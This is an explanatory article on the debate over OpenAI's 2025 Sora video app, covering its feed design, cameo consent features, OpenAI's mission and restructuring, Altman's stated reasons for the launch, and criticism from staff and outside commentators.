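# The debate over OpenAI's launch of the Sora app

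## What the Sora app was and why its launch raised a question about OpenAI's mission

Sora was a phone app for making, sharing and scrolling short AI-generated videos. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, released it on 30 September 2025 together with Sora 2, the AI model that produced the videos. The app looked and worked much like TikTok, but it had no camera footage. OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that very advanced AI benefits everyone, and within a day some of its own researchers publicly expressed unease about how a feed of AI-generated videos fitted that mission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, responded to them. The debate was about both the app and how a company with a charitable mission should decide what to sell.

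### The model

Sora 2 turned a written description or a photo into a video with matching dialogue and sound effects. Clips in the app could last up to ten seconds, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025). The model could follow instructions across several shots while keeping the scene consistent. OpenAI demonstrated it in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) with videos of gymnastics routines, a backflip on a paddleboard and a figure skater jumping with a cat on her head. OpenAI had previewed an earlier Sora model in February 2024 and released a faster version that December. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) presented that version as a standalone product on a website, with no social app.

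OpenAI's main example was a missed basketball shot. In videos from earlier models, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway because the prompt had asked for a basket, whereas in Sora 2's videos it bounced off the backboard. To predict where a missed ball goes, a system needs some grasp of how balls and backboards behave. Researchers call this a world model, meaning an internal model of an environment that lets an AI system predict what happens next. OpenAI argued that systems with this ability would be critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world. A few well-chosen clips are weak evidence of how deeply Sora 2 understood it, and the company admitted that the model still made many mistakes.

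OpenAI could have released Sora 2 without a social network, offering it only through its website and to software developers, as it already planned to do. Many critics admired the model but objected to the feed. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push*, reported for TechCrunch that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher and Harvard professor, called Sora 2 "technically amazing" but warned in the same post that it was too early for OpenAI to congratulate itself on avoiding the pitfalls of social media.

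### The app

A user typed a prompt to generate a clip, then decided whether to post it. Other users could remix a posted clip into their own version. Users could not add footage from a phone's camera roll, as BGR's *OpenAI Unleashes Sora 2 Alongside A New TikTok-Like App For AI Videos* noted, so the model generated everything on the feed.

A feed is a stream of posts that software selects and ranks for each user. By default, Sora's feed heavily favoured videos from people the user followed or interacted with, and videos likely to inspire the user's own. Users could also tell the software in plain words what they wanted to see. OpenAI said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed, which distanced it from engagement optimisation, the practice of ranking or designing a feed to maximise measured behaviour such as viewing time, likes and return visits.

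It was hard to judge from outside how far the app kept that distance. In a version dated February 2026, OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) listed signals that the ranking software might use, including views, likes, comments, remixes, the user's approximate location and, unless the user switched this off, their ChatGPT history. An engagement-optimised feed uses much the same data. OpenAI's statement could still be true, because software can use likes as an input while being optimised for something else, and OpenAI's stated aim was to predict what a user would enjoy and build on. But users had to trust OpenAI about that aim, because a list of inputs doesn't show what the software is optimised for.

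The app's distinguishing feature was the cameo, which put a consenting person's face and voice into generated videos. (OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters".) To make one, a user recorded a short video with sound in the app, which captured their likeness and checked their identity. The user then chose who else could use the cameo and could withdraw that permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included their cameo, even other people's unposted drafts. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) added that users could set rules for their cameo, such as that it always wear a fedora.

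To protect people who had not opted in, OpenAI at launch refused text prompts for videos of public figures and restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people. Every clip carried a visible watermark and hidden data recording its origin. The company also tested its filters on thousands of prompts designed to get past them. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the filters caught 98.4% of sexual content using someone's likeness and 95.1% of violence and gore, so about one violent video in twenty got through in this test. Teenagers had tighter content limits and a default cap on continuous scrolling, and parents could adjust some of the settings through ChatGPT.

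OpenAI gave the app to its whole staff about a week before the public release, which was limited to iPhone users in the United States and Canada who had an invitation. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that an Android version would follow. OpenAI said it used invitations so that people would join with their friends, and so that it could start small and learn from what they did. The company calls the second approach iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems early so that society can adjust to each one before stronger ones arrive. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a summary of the venture capital firm's interview with the Sora team, presents the release of Sora 2 as a necessary step in preparing society for stronger systems.

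The app was free at first, with usage limits that depended on available compute. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models, and generating video uses a lot of it. OpenAI's only stated plan for making money from the app was to let people pay for extra videos when demand exceeded the available compute.

The week before Sora's launch, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had launched Vibes, a feed of short AI videos inside its Meta AI app, as O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*. Both companies recommended new videos based on what people had already engaged with, and critics complained that both were filling the internet with slop, their word for low-value AI content produced in bulk. Zeff thought that OpenAI had started with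 better safeguards than Meta. In *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, published in the business newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson compared the apps using an old rule of thumb that 90% of users consume, 9% edit or pass things on and 1% create. He placed Vibes with the 90% and Sora with the 9%, and he much preferred Vibes. That is one viewer's taste, but it points to a difficulty for OpenAI, because an app that favours making videos over watching them may bore the people who came to watch, who are usually the majority.

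### The mission and the charter

Unlike Meta, OpenAI has a charitable mission to reconcile with running a video feed. OpenAI states in its charter, a short public statement of principles, that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company adds that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the term for a trustee's obligation to put someone else's interests first. It expects to need "substantial resources" to fulfil its mission and promises to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise the broad benefit.

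OpenAI's charter has no test for consumer products, so both sides of the Sora debate can find support in it. A defender can point to OpenAI's need for resources, since AI research is expensive and a popular app might help pay for it. A critic can point to the passage where OpenAI commits to leading in areas "directly aligned with our mission and expertise", and ask how a feed of comic videos qualifies. The critic's reading is a bit of a stretch, because the passage commits OpenAI to lead in certain areas but doesn't forbid it to enter others.

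OpenAI's earliest descriptions of itself would have better supported the critic's case. Fortune (2026) reviewed the company's filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 OpenAI wanted to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no for-profit arm at that time.

### Who controlled OpenAI in autumn 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investment, the cap was 100 times the amount invested, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

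When the Sora app came out, OpenAI was partway through replacing this arrangement. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two state attorneys general had power over the change: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is legally registered, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and OpenAI dropped the first plan after she and Bonta pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025 the company proposed a hybrid, according to The Decoder. The nonprofit would still control the business, which would become a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

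The review was at a delicate stage in the weeks before the launch. On 5 September the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about their "serious concerns" over ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported. Six days later the chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor (2025), promised in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the mission would always guide safety decisions in the new company. Bonta met Altman that month and told Bloomberg he came away "encouraged", in an interview published in Insurance Journal as *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He also wanted to ensure that the "stated safety mission of OpenAI as a nonprofit remains front and center". Zeff quoted that remark the day after the Sora launch, and it has been associated with the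 app since, although Bonta was talking about the restructuring and not about video.

The restructuring ended four weeks after the launch. Bonta and OpenAI agreed on terms on 27 October, Jennings announced the next day that she would not object, and OpenAI declared the change complete. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed that the business would publish the charter.

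OpenAI removed its old cap on returns. According to its page *Our structure*, the Foundation received ordinary shares amounting to 26% of the company, while Microsoft holds roughly 27% and staff and other investors hold 47%. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and pointed out that it would grow as the company succeeded, leaving more for philanthropy. This gives the charity a direct financial interest in popular products. Supporters will see that as a source of funds for good works, but sceptics will object that the body meant to restrain the business also profits from its growth.

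Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of a coalition that had campaigned on the deal, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the result because the same people could sit on both boards, KPBS (2025) reported. At the start, every OpenAI Foundation director except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board, and the terms require only one more to leave it within a year. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor, told Fortune that the boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither body's mission explicitly mentions it. The mission-only rule partly addresses his concern, because it binds directors on safety even if the mission statement omits it.

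It is less clear that the rule covers something like Sora. A feed that takes up people's evenings without endangering anyone may not count as a safety issue, in which case the directors can weigh revenue as usual. Bonta did obtain a promise that OpenAI would keep working to reduce risks to "teens and others", which would cover some of the harms people associate with feeds. But OpenAI could still decide for itself whether an entertainment app belonged in its plans.

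### Older complaints

People inside OpenAI had argued over its priorities well before Sora. Jan Leike co-led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future superhuman AI under control. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that he resigned in May 2024, declaring that safety, culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products". News also came out around then that OpenAI had failed to give the team compute it had promised. Leike objected to what the company put first, so even a product that was harmless to its users could support his complaint, because chips generating videos can't train a research model at the same time.

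Altman had himself voiced a separate worry, about feeds. On a podcast in June 2025, which Zeff quotes, he spoke of "the big misalignment of social media". He said feed algorithms had kept users on the site by giving them what they seemed to want in the moment, but had done unintended damage to society and perhaps to the users too. He was describing engagement optimisation, and "misalignment" is the AI safety field's word for a system that pursues something other than what people really want from it. Altman and his critics therefore agreed about the danger before the app existed, but differed over whether OpenAI could run a feed and avoid it. Altman published principles at launch that were meant to prevent that damage. Zeff was doubtful, because he thought the incentives of running a feed lead companies to build addictive apps even though none set out to. If he is right, a company's good intentions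 at launch are weak evidence compared with what it does once it has users to keep. The Sora app opened on 30 September 2025 and closed on 26 April 2026.

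## OpenAI's case for launching the app

Altman gave his reasons for the app in stages. In *Sora 2*, a launch-day post on his blog, he described a "ChatGPT for creativity" moment and wrote about fun, art and a new way to connect with friends, but didn't mention AGI, research or money. He brought up money the next day in a reply to a critic on X. On 8 October he added two more reasons in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: people needed time to get used to AI video, and the research behind it might matter for AGI.

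He probably did not make up the later reasons in response to the criticism, since the Sora team had already made the research argument in OpenAI's launch announcement and the company already had a policy of releasing systems early. Still, his launch-day reasons most closely match how the app came about. Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead on Sora, told Sequoia Capital that the idea grew out of watching colleagues share and remix AI images. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, said the project started around 4 July, less than three months before the launch.

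### Money

A critic on X wrote that Altman had been saying "we need 7 trillion dollars and 10GW to cure cancer" two weeks earlier and was now launching "AI slop videos marketed as personalized ads". Altman replied that "we do mostly need the capital for build AI that can do science", according to *What everyone is saying about Sora* in the technology newsletter Platformer. He said that "almost all of our research effort" went to AGI, and that it was also nice to show people new products, make them smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

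OpenAI's argument is that AI capable of doing science is very expensive, a popular app can help pay for it, and running the app takes little away from research. The expense is hard to dispute. In an OpenAI (2025) livestream four weeks after the launch, Altman put the company's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over many years. He had told Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, that he expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for its infrastructure deals.

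It is much less clear that the app could help. Many users were making memes for two or three friends, and Altman told Stratechery that "there is no ad model that can support the cost" of that. He thought people would have to pay per video in some cases, which he told a16z was a very different way of charging from what OpenAI had been considering. OpenAI had launched the app partly to make money, but did not yet know how it would do so. That is normal for a start-up, and Altman defended it on the technology talk show TBPN by saying that the product was ten days old and had to win people over first. He also told the hosts that sales of Sora 2 to software developers were growing faster than for any new model he could remember, though this is a better argument for selling the model than for running a feed.

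Altman told a16z that OpenAI wouldn't "throw like tons of compute" at Sora. His next sentence was garbled, but he seems to have meant that the app would use only a small fraction of the company's total. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, understood it that way and added that the amount would still be large in absolute terms. Altman said that research almost always got the chips first when they ran short, but that when a new feature went viral, as Sora just had, "research will temporarily sacrifice some GPUs". When the TBPN hosts asked how he divided compute between Sora and everything else, he answered that he now spent his days getting more of it. He gave no figure for Sora's share, so someone who shared Jan Leike's old complaint about shiny products could not check how much the app was taking from research.

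### Getting people used to AI video

Altman based his argument about the public on the response to ChatGPT. Before it came out, he told a16z, people said that AGI wasn't happening or that they didn't care, and afterwards they suddenly cared a lot. He concluded that society and technology have to develop together, and that "you can't just drop the thing at the end". He said that video models would soon be able to "deepfake anyone" and that video affects people more strongly than text, so he thought it important "to give society a taste of what's coming".

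Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, made the same case to Sequoia Capital. He expected later versions of the cameo to know a user's relationships and upbringing, and eventually to become "copies of yourself running around in Sora" that did tasks and reported back. He said OpenAI didn't want to be "dropping bombshells on the world" when research reached that point. He compared Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first ChatGPT, which was good enough for ordinary people to use but far weaker than later models. He therefore thought it was a good time to start working out "the rules of the road".

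This argument has some merit, because companies learn things from a release that they can't learn beforehand. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had talked to many owners of films and characters before the launch, but it still turned out that they reacted very differently to video than to still images. The argument doesn't obviously justify a feed, though, because a website would also have let people try the model. OpenAI's best answer is probably Sahai's claim that the app drew a much wider range of people than the earlier version of Sora, which had attracted a niche crowd of AI film-makers.

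A harder problem is that OpenAI was helping to bring about the change it was preparing people for. Its early warning was a service if deepfakes of anyone were coming anyway, but if OpenAI made them come sooner or spread further, it was partly warning people about the effects of its own app.

### Whether someone else would have done it

A former OpenAI engineer, speaking anonymously, told NPR, "If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have" (*Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal'*, 2025). The engineer called the launch the right business decision and saw no reason for OpenAI not to try to dominate the market. OpenAI itself declined to comment for the article.

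Meta's Vibes was already out, and Google had a strong video model, Veo 3, so it's very plausible that someone else would have built a popular AI video app if OpenAI hadn't. OpenAI's decision may still have made a difference. NPR reported that personalised AI slop only took off with the Sora app. Timing and scale matter if people need time to adjust. Another former employee worried about the competition itself, and expected companies to "bend the rules to stay competitive".

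The engineer's argument would be stronger if it added that a careful company should launch this kind of app first and set the norms. Asking for consent before using someone's face is a good norm. But this defence holds only if OpenAI stays more careful than its rivals even while competing with them.

### Research

Altman admitted to a16z that on the surface Sora "does not look like it's AGI-relevant", but he bet that really good world models would turn out to be "much more important to AGI than people think".

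Peebles explained to Sequoia Capital why a video generator might contain a model of the world. Engineers add a lot of noise to real videos and train a neural network to predict the noise. To make a new clip, the network removes noise step by step from the whole clip at once. It treats the clip as many small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a short time, and every block can use information from all the others. This helps the network keep track of an object when something passes in front of it. Peebles argued that a network can only get good at this task by learning how things in the world behave, and that it learns more as engineers add compute and data. A model learns less from a second of video than from the same amount of text, but there is far more video to learn from.

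He hoped that scientists would one day run experiments inside such a model instead of in a laboratory, which would need at least one more jump as big as the one to Sora 2. He guessed that the first discovery would be in classical physics, such as a better theory of turbulence. He expected video to be a poor way to learn quantum mechanics, because nobody can film it. If he is right, Sora could contribute to the AI scientist that Altman says the money is for.

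OpenAI could have done all this research without letting anyone post a clip. Altman said that ChatGPT had helped OpenAI build better models, so perhaps Sora's users would help too, but he didn't explain how their memes would improve a world model. Product and research goals can also conflict. Peebles said that the team sometimes chose training data, such as anime, to make the model more fun. A model probably learns little about aerodynamics from a cartoon dragon, but Peebles thought it might still learn something from simplified drawings, so the harm to the research may be small.

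### Enjoyment

Altman told a16z that AI couldn't be only about making people "ruthlessly efficient" and that there had to be some "fun and joy and delight along the way". This may be his most direct answer to the charter, though it sounds like the lightest of his reasons. If OpenAI's job is to benefit humanity, then entertaining people counts for something.

This reason also best explains why OpenAI built a social app. Sahai told Sequoia Capital that once cameos worked, the staff's test feed filled entirely with videos of each other. He didn't think the team would have launched an AI feed without that human side. OpenAI considered putting Sora inside ChatGPT, but Altman told Stratechery that people use ChatGPT for very private things and might have wondered whether they should still confide in it.

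He also believed that many more people would make things if it were easier. Early figures seemed to support this. Peebles told TBPN that 70% of users were creating videos, while Altman's figure for the first few days was "30-something percent" of active users. They may have been counting different things, and both figures may have been higher because users had just been invited to try something new.

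Altman answered those who saw only slop by pointing to the history of ChatGPT. When it launched, there was a lot of "who needs this and where is AGI", he wrote in his full X reply, which is reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*. He told TBPN that people had also called early GPT writing "total crap", and that some authors now found the models useful. That's a fair warning against judging a technology by its first version, but plenty of products deserved the early doubts about them, and people remember ChatGPT because it succeeded. Better videos also wouldn't address objections to the feed itself, and they might make it harder to stop scrolling.

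### How the feed was meant to be different

In his launch post, Altman admitted to "some trepidation" and described his fear of everyone being "sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed". RL, or reinforcement learning, trains software by rewarding it for results, in this case presumably for keeping people watching. He set out four principles for the app: to optimise for long-term satisfaction, encourage users to control their feed, put creation first and help users achieve their long-term goals.

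Dimson had worked on Instagram's early ranking system and knew how feeds go wrong. He told Sequoia Capital that Instagram used to show posts in chronological order, so an account that posted twenty times a day buried a friend's one photo. Ranking fixed this, and in early tests people posted more. Later, pressure from advertising and a growing share of posts from strangers gave the company reasons to keep people scrolling. OpenAI blamed many of other apps' problems on the way they make money. Its plan to charge for extra videos was a sensible response, because a company that charges for making videos has less reason to keep people watching them. But Altman didn't rule out advertising. He told Stratechery that there was probably "some good ad model for Sora", and said in the same interview that economic incentives had turned other social products into entertainment.

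Several features were supposed to put the principles into practice:

- **Ranking.** The feed's preference for posts that might prompt a new video was meant to put creation first. Among the ranking signals OpenAI also listed the poster's follower count, the success of their past posts and users' requests to see less of something. The company could also remove low-quality engagement bait.
- **Steering.** OpenAI built the recommender on its language models, which is how it could follow typed requests. Altman's examples included more relaxing videos, or videos on a single interest.
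- **Scrolling reminders.** After a few videos on one theme, the app might suggest making one. Sahai contrasted this with casinos, whose designers try to make sure that gamblers never reach a point where they have to decide anything.
- **Wellbeing checks.** The app would poll users from time to time about how they were doing and offer to adjust their feed.
- **Teenagers.** OpenAI limited how many videos they could see in the feed each day and set stricter rules for their cameos. Adults couldn't start conversations with them, according to OpenAI's safety page, and parents could turn off personalised ranking or direct messages.

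Most of these features nudge people or give them options, so they help least when someone can't stop scrolling and doesn't want to change a setting. The firmest limits applied only to teenagers. Altman's fourth principle allowed for bad habits: "if you truly just want to doom scroll and be angry, then ok". He added that he wanted people to feel their time was well spent, and didn't want to be paternalistic about what that meant. But it's very hard for software to distinguish what someone truly wants from what they keep tapping on, a failure Altman himself had called the big misalignment of social media.

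### The six-month promise

As a test of the principle about long-term satisfaction, Altman wrote that most users, "looking back on the past 6 months", should feel that using Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would "make significant changes", and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would "discontinue offering the service".

Few companies promise to close a product if it isn't good for people, and OpenAI named a period and a standard for judging that. The test was still loose. Users would have to guess what their lives would have been like without the app, and those who had quit might never answer. A majority could be happy while a large minority did badly, and people who appeared in deepfakes without using the app wouldn't count. Altman didn't say who would survey users or whether OpenAI would publish the answers, and Mowshowitz thought companies usually hide bad results.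 Asked in a late October question session why OpenAI would build something so much like TikTok, Altman said that he worried about addiction too and asked people to judge the company by what it did, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI live blog* reported.

The app's first users would have reached six months of use on 30 March 2026. OpenAI announced on 24 March that it was closing the app, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

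## The reservations of OpenAI researchers and outside safety commentators

Some OpenAI employees had doubts about the app, and those who posted under their own names expressed them politely. John Hallman, who works on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model), wrote that he "felt some concern" when he learned about the release. He also praised the Sora team for doing what he thought was the best job it could of designing a positive experience. *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop* (Field, 2025), published in The Verge, quotes him alongside Boaz Barak, who felt a "mix of worry and excitement". Barak was happy with some of the safeguards but pointed out that OpenAI could learn only so much before people started using the product. Altman had given much the same reason for releasing things early. Barak was objecting to colleagues declaring success, and his post does not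 seem to call for cancelling the launch.

Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, thought there was a "moral panic" about short videos. He basically agreed with Neil Postman, the media critic who argued that television was bad for public life. But he wasn't sure that short videos were much worse than constantly watching TV, or that AI slop was worse than human slop. He did think a feed of only AI videos was a worse product than one that mixed them with human work.

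Former staff had less reason to be tactful. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, used the launch to recruit for Periodic Labs, a start-up that aims to speed up science by combining AI with physical experiments. It had $300 million from investors, according to the AI newsletter Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop*. Pandey's pitch suggests that he expected Sora to put some researchers off, but not that it did. A former employee who spoke anonymously to NPR said it was legitimate to fear that OpenAI's safety protections would drop over time.

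### What staff said in private

The technology news site The Information reported that about 630 of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees had previously worked at Meta, and that this made some of their colleagues uneasy. Parekh (2025), in *AI*, quoted long passages of the same article about the reaction to Sora. Two current employees told The Information that some staff had questioned, on Slack and in companywide meetings, whether the app was the right direction for OpenAI. Some were particularly worried about whether the company could moderate comments and messages, a practical concern that Hallman and Barak hadn't raised.

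Altman answered on Slack in September, so the argument inside the company had apparently begun by launch day. He conceded that Sora didn't necessarily further the goal of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intellectual capacity, but said that people would still want fun, lighthearted content even once it existed. Meta had been making a similar pitch to the researchers it was trying to hire. Altman later made a stronger case to a16z, saying that world models might matter a lot for AGI. That claim is in slight tension with what he had first told staff, but the two are compatible because he presented the later one as a bet.

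The evidence consists of a handful of public posts, most of them ambivalent, and some second-hand accounts of complaints. It doesn't show what OpenAI's employees as a whole thought of the app. An employee-led group circulated a survey about whether the culture was becoming too much like Meta's, but that was at the beginning of 2025, months before the app launched, and the article gave no results. The available remarks probably aren't typical, because people tend to soften criticism of their employer when they use their own names, and those who talk to reporters anonymously are often unhappier than their colleagues.

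### Mowshowitz's case against the feed

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who thinks it would be very unwise to build AGI soon, wrote one of the most detailed criticisms from outside OpenAI. He loved Sora 2 as a video generator and was glad for OpenAI to make money by selling it. He thought racing to build AGI was reckless but could see why people would do it, because the potential benefits are so large, whereas he saw no such excuse for an endless scroll of ten-second AI videos.

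Mowshowitz begins by arguing that the critics of television were mostly right, although people often cite old fears about new media to show that such fears are silly. In his view, television did not make people violent, as the critics had predicted, but it did crowd out other activities and let companies manipulate children. He finds it obvious that an algorithmic feed of short videos is worse for people than television, and that an AI-generated feed would be worse still if a company optimised it hard enough for the usual engagement metrics.

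The claim about short videos is plausible, but Mowshowitz admitted that nobody has a controlled experiment on how they have affected people's lives. He and roon have different intuitions and little evidence to decide between them. The claim about AI feeds depends on how OpenAI ranks the videos, and the company said it wasn't optimising for time spent. So Mowshowitz went through Altman's principles one at a time to argue that OpenAI either couldn't or wouldn't keep them.

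He told OpenAI that for long-term satisfaction, "You don't have a training signal worth a damn." Ranking software learns from results. A like arrives in seconds, but a user's verdict on the past six months arrives after the product has changed, and it doesn't show which videos or design choices were responsible. He expected OpenAI to fall back on short-term metrics, as other companies had. He cited Elon Musk, who had talked about maximising "unregretted user minutes" on Twitter but later dropped the word "unregretted".

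He is probably right about choosing the next video but too pessimistic about designing the feed. OpenAI could have given randomly chosen groups of users different versions for several months and then asked each group how it felt. That would have been slow, but it would have shown which version people were happiest with. It's less clear whether the company would have acted on the answer if that version made less money. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. He thought market forces stop most social media companies from keeping such promises, but that OpenAI might resist those forces for a while because the app was more of a side business. He also asked the company to publish its satisfaction data over time.

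Mowshowitz wanted the second principle, user control, to work. He said he would use Instagram more if he could filter it by typing what he wanted, and he credited OpenAI with offering more control than Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. But he thought other companies didn't offer this because they believe users dislike making choices, and because TikTok succeeded by watching how people behaved and mostly ignoring what they said they wanted. He also complained that Sora seemed to forget a typed request after one session and had nowhere to store lasting preferences. He hadn't tried the feature himself, since it seemed to work only on iPhones and he had an Android phone. OpenAI still listed steerable ranking among the feed's principles in February 2026.

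Mowshowitz rejected the third principle, which put creation first. Most people aren't creators, he argued, and they would stop making videos once they realised that each one got about five views. But the Sora team told Sequoia Capital that nearly everyone made a video on their first day. The lowest early figure came from Altman, who told staff in October that 20% to 30% of users created videos, as The Information reported. Even 20% is double the share that Ben Thompson's rule of thumb gives to creators and editors combined. Still, Mowshowitz was predicting what would happen after the novelty wore off, and figures from the first month can't test that.

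He mostly didn't believe the fourth principle, that OpenAI would help users achieve their long-term goals. He couldn't see how an AI video network would get anyone fit or teach them to run a business, and he doubted that OpenAI would do it even if it knew how. He did believe that OpenAI was favouring videos from friends. But he expected users to run out of these quickly, which he thought was why Facebook and Instagram had moved on to strangers' posts.

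One detail of the launch supported his suspicions. Field also found that users couldn't delete a Sora account without losing their ChatGPT account, and couldn't sign up again with the same email address or phone number. OpenAI said it was working on a fix, so the problem may have resulted from building the app in under three months. It was still an unfortunate start, because OpenAI had promised to care whether people were better off using the app.

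Mowshowitz said he would change his mind if the app turned out to be something he would want his own family to use, which would mean OpenAI had solved an alignment problem that had seemed impossible to him in practice.

### Distraction and incentives

Shakeel Hashim, who writes about AI policy for Transformer, was more interested in OpenAI's priorities than in whether the feed was bad for people. In the same week as Sora, the company had launched a way to buy things inside ChatGPT, and the week before it had released a personal assistant called Pulse. Hashim thought OpenAI seemed to be trying to do everything before it was ready. He contrasted it with its rival Anthropic, which had just released what was seemingly the world's best coding model. Coding models earn money and can speed up AI research, so he suspected that Anthropic's narrower focus would serve it better in the race to AGI.

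A long list of products is weak evidence of distraction by itself. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees, and someone who builds a checkout page would probably not otherwise be training frontier models. The argument is stronger where projects compete for the same thing, such as chips or executives' attention. OpenAI came close to accepting this argument when it closed the app. Axios reported at the time that Sora had been consuming significant compute and that OpenAI was putting capital, chips and business products ahead of experimental bets. OpenAI's head of applications called Sora a "side quest", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sora never understood what makes social media work*.

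Hashim also worried that if Sora or shopping brought in more money than better models did, OpenAI would find it hard not to put them first, even if AGI might eventually be worth far more. This casts doubt on Lowe's hope that a side business could resist the market. The app could stay a side business only if it didn't make much money, and Altman had said that making money was one of the reasons for it.

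Other parts of OpenAI showed some signs of this kind of pressure. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* described a report that engagement metrics were starting to take precedence in post-training, the stage when a company tunes a finished model's behavior, such as how it talks to users. If accurate, the report supports Hashim's general worry, though it concerned ChatGPT. The pressure came from the company's overall growth targets, so Sora can't have caused it.

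Hashim then undercut his own complaint, writing that he wasn't sure Anthropic's focus was a good thing and that people might one day wish an AI video feed had distracted Anthropic too. People who think AGI is coming too fast to be made safe may see a benefit in a developer wasting its time on memes.

This is half a joke, but it raises a real difficulty for safety-minded critics of the app. If Sora had made a lot of money, as Altman hoped, it could have paid for more AGI research and made AGI arrive sooner. If it lost money and used up chips, it slowed OpenAI down, but possibly slowed its safety research too, and other companies would have kept going. Someone who wants AGI to arrive later therefore has no obvious reason to object to the distraction, and needs a separate argument, like Mowshowitz's, that the feed itself does harm.

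### What the app implied about AGI timelines

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, asked why OpenAI would spend "staff time and intellectual energy" on the app if it expected AGI within the current US presidency, which ends in January 2029. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argued that a company that thought its technology was about to run much of the economy wouldn't be trying "to make a quick buck" from ads on deepfake videos. He concluded that OpenAI had realised its technology, though impressive, wasn't powerful enough to transform the world all at once. He saw Altman's plan to let adults generate erotica in ChatGPT as another sign of this.

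Newport got one fact wrong, since the app didn't launch with ads. The bigger problem is that the inference only works if a company expecting AGI soon would have been much less likely to launch the app than a company that wasn't. Suppose someone starts out evenly split on whether OpenAI's leaders expected AGI by 2029. If they think leaders who did would launch such an app with a probability of 40%, and leaders who didn't with a probability of 60%, then seeing the launch should lower their estimate from 50% to 40%. To get anywhere near Newport's conclusion, they would need to think the first group very unlikely to launch it. With 10% in place of 40%, the estimate falls to about 14%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

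A figure as low as 10% is hard to defend. A company that expects AGI soon still has to pay for it, and may want money more urgently for that reason. Its investors may not share its expectations and may want to see products. The app also took less than three months to build, so it didn't take a huge amount of staff time. But chips were scarce, and a company that really thought it was a few years from AGI might protect its managers' attention more carefully than OpenAI did. The launch is probably weak evidence for longer timelines.

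However, OpenAI let employees sell up to $10.3 billion of their shares around the time of the launch, and they sold only $6.6 billion. Transformer took this as a sign that many would rather hold on and sell later. That confidence in the share price doesn't look much like the loss of faith that Newport described, though employees could have it without expecting AGI.

CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* argued that the app might be part of the AGI effort after all. Likes, views and comments on Sora would help OpenAI build a world simulator, just as conversations with ChatGPT help it improve its text models. This fills a gap in Altman's case, since he never explained how users' memes would help with research. But the argument isn't very convincing, because a like shows that somebody enjoyed a video and is little evidence that the objects in it moved correctly. Users might also report physical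 mistakes, which would be more useful, though OpenAI could have collected those reports without a feed.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later made the link to AGI look even weaker. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a 2026 interview about the company's renewed focus on text models, he called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree". However, the company told Axios that the Sora team would keep working on world simulation for robotics. Video research could therefore still matter, but that is a reason to develop the model and offers little support for the app.

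### Where the critics disagreed

People who worry about AI disagreed about how bad the app was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, said that short videos were "not nearly the final boss". He thought "AI parasitism", by which he seems to have meant chatbots that take over vulnerable users' lives, was worse and advancing faster. As a test, he asked whether short videos had destroyed a huge number of previously long-lasting marriages.

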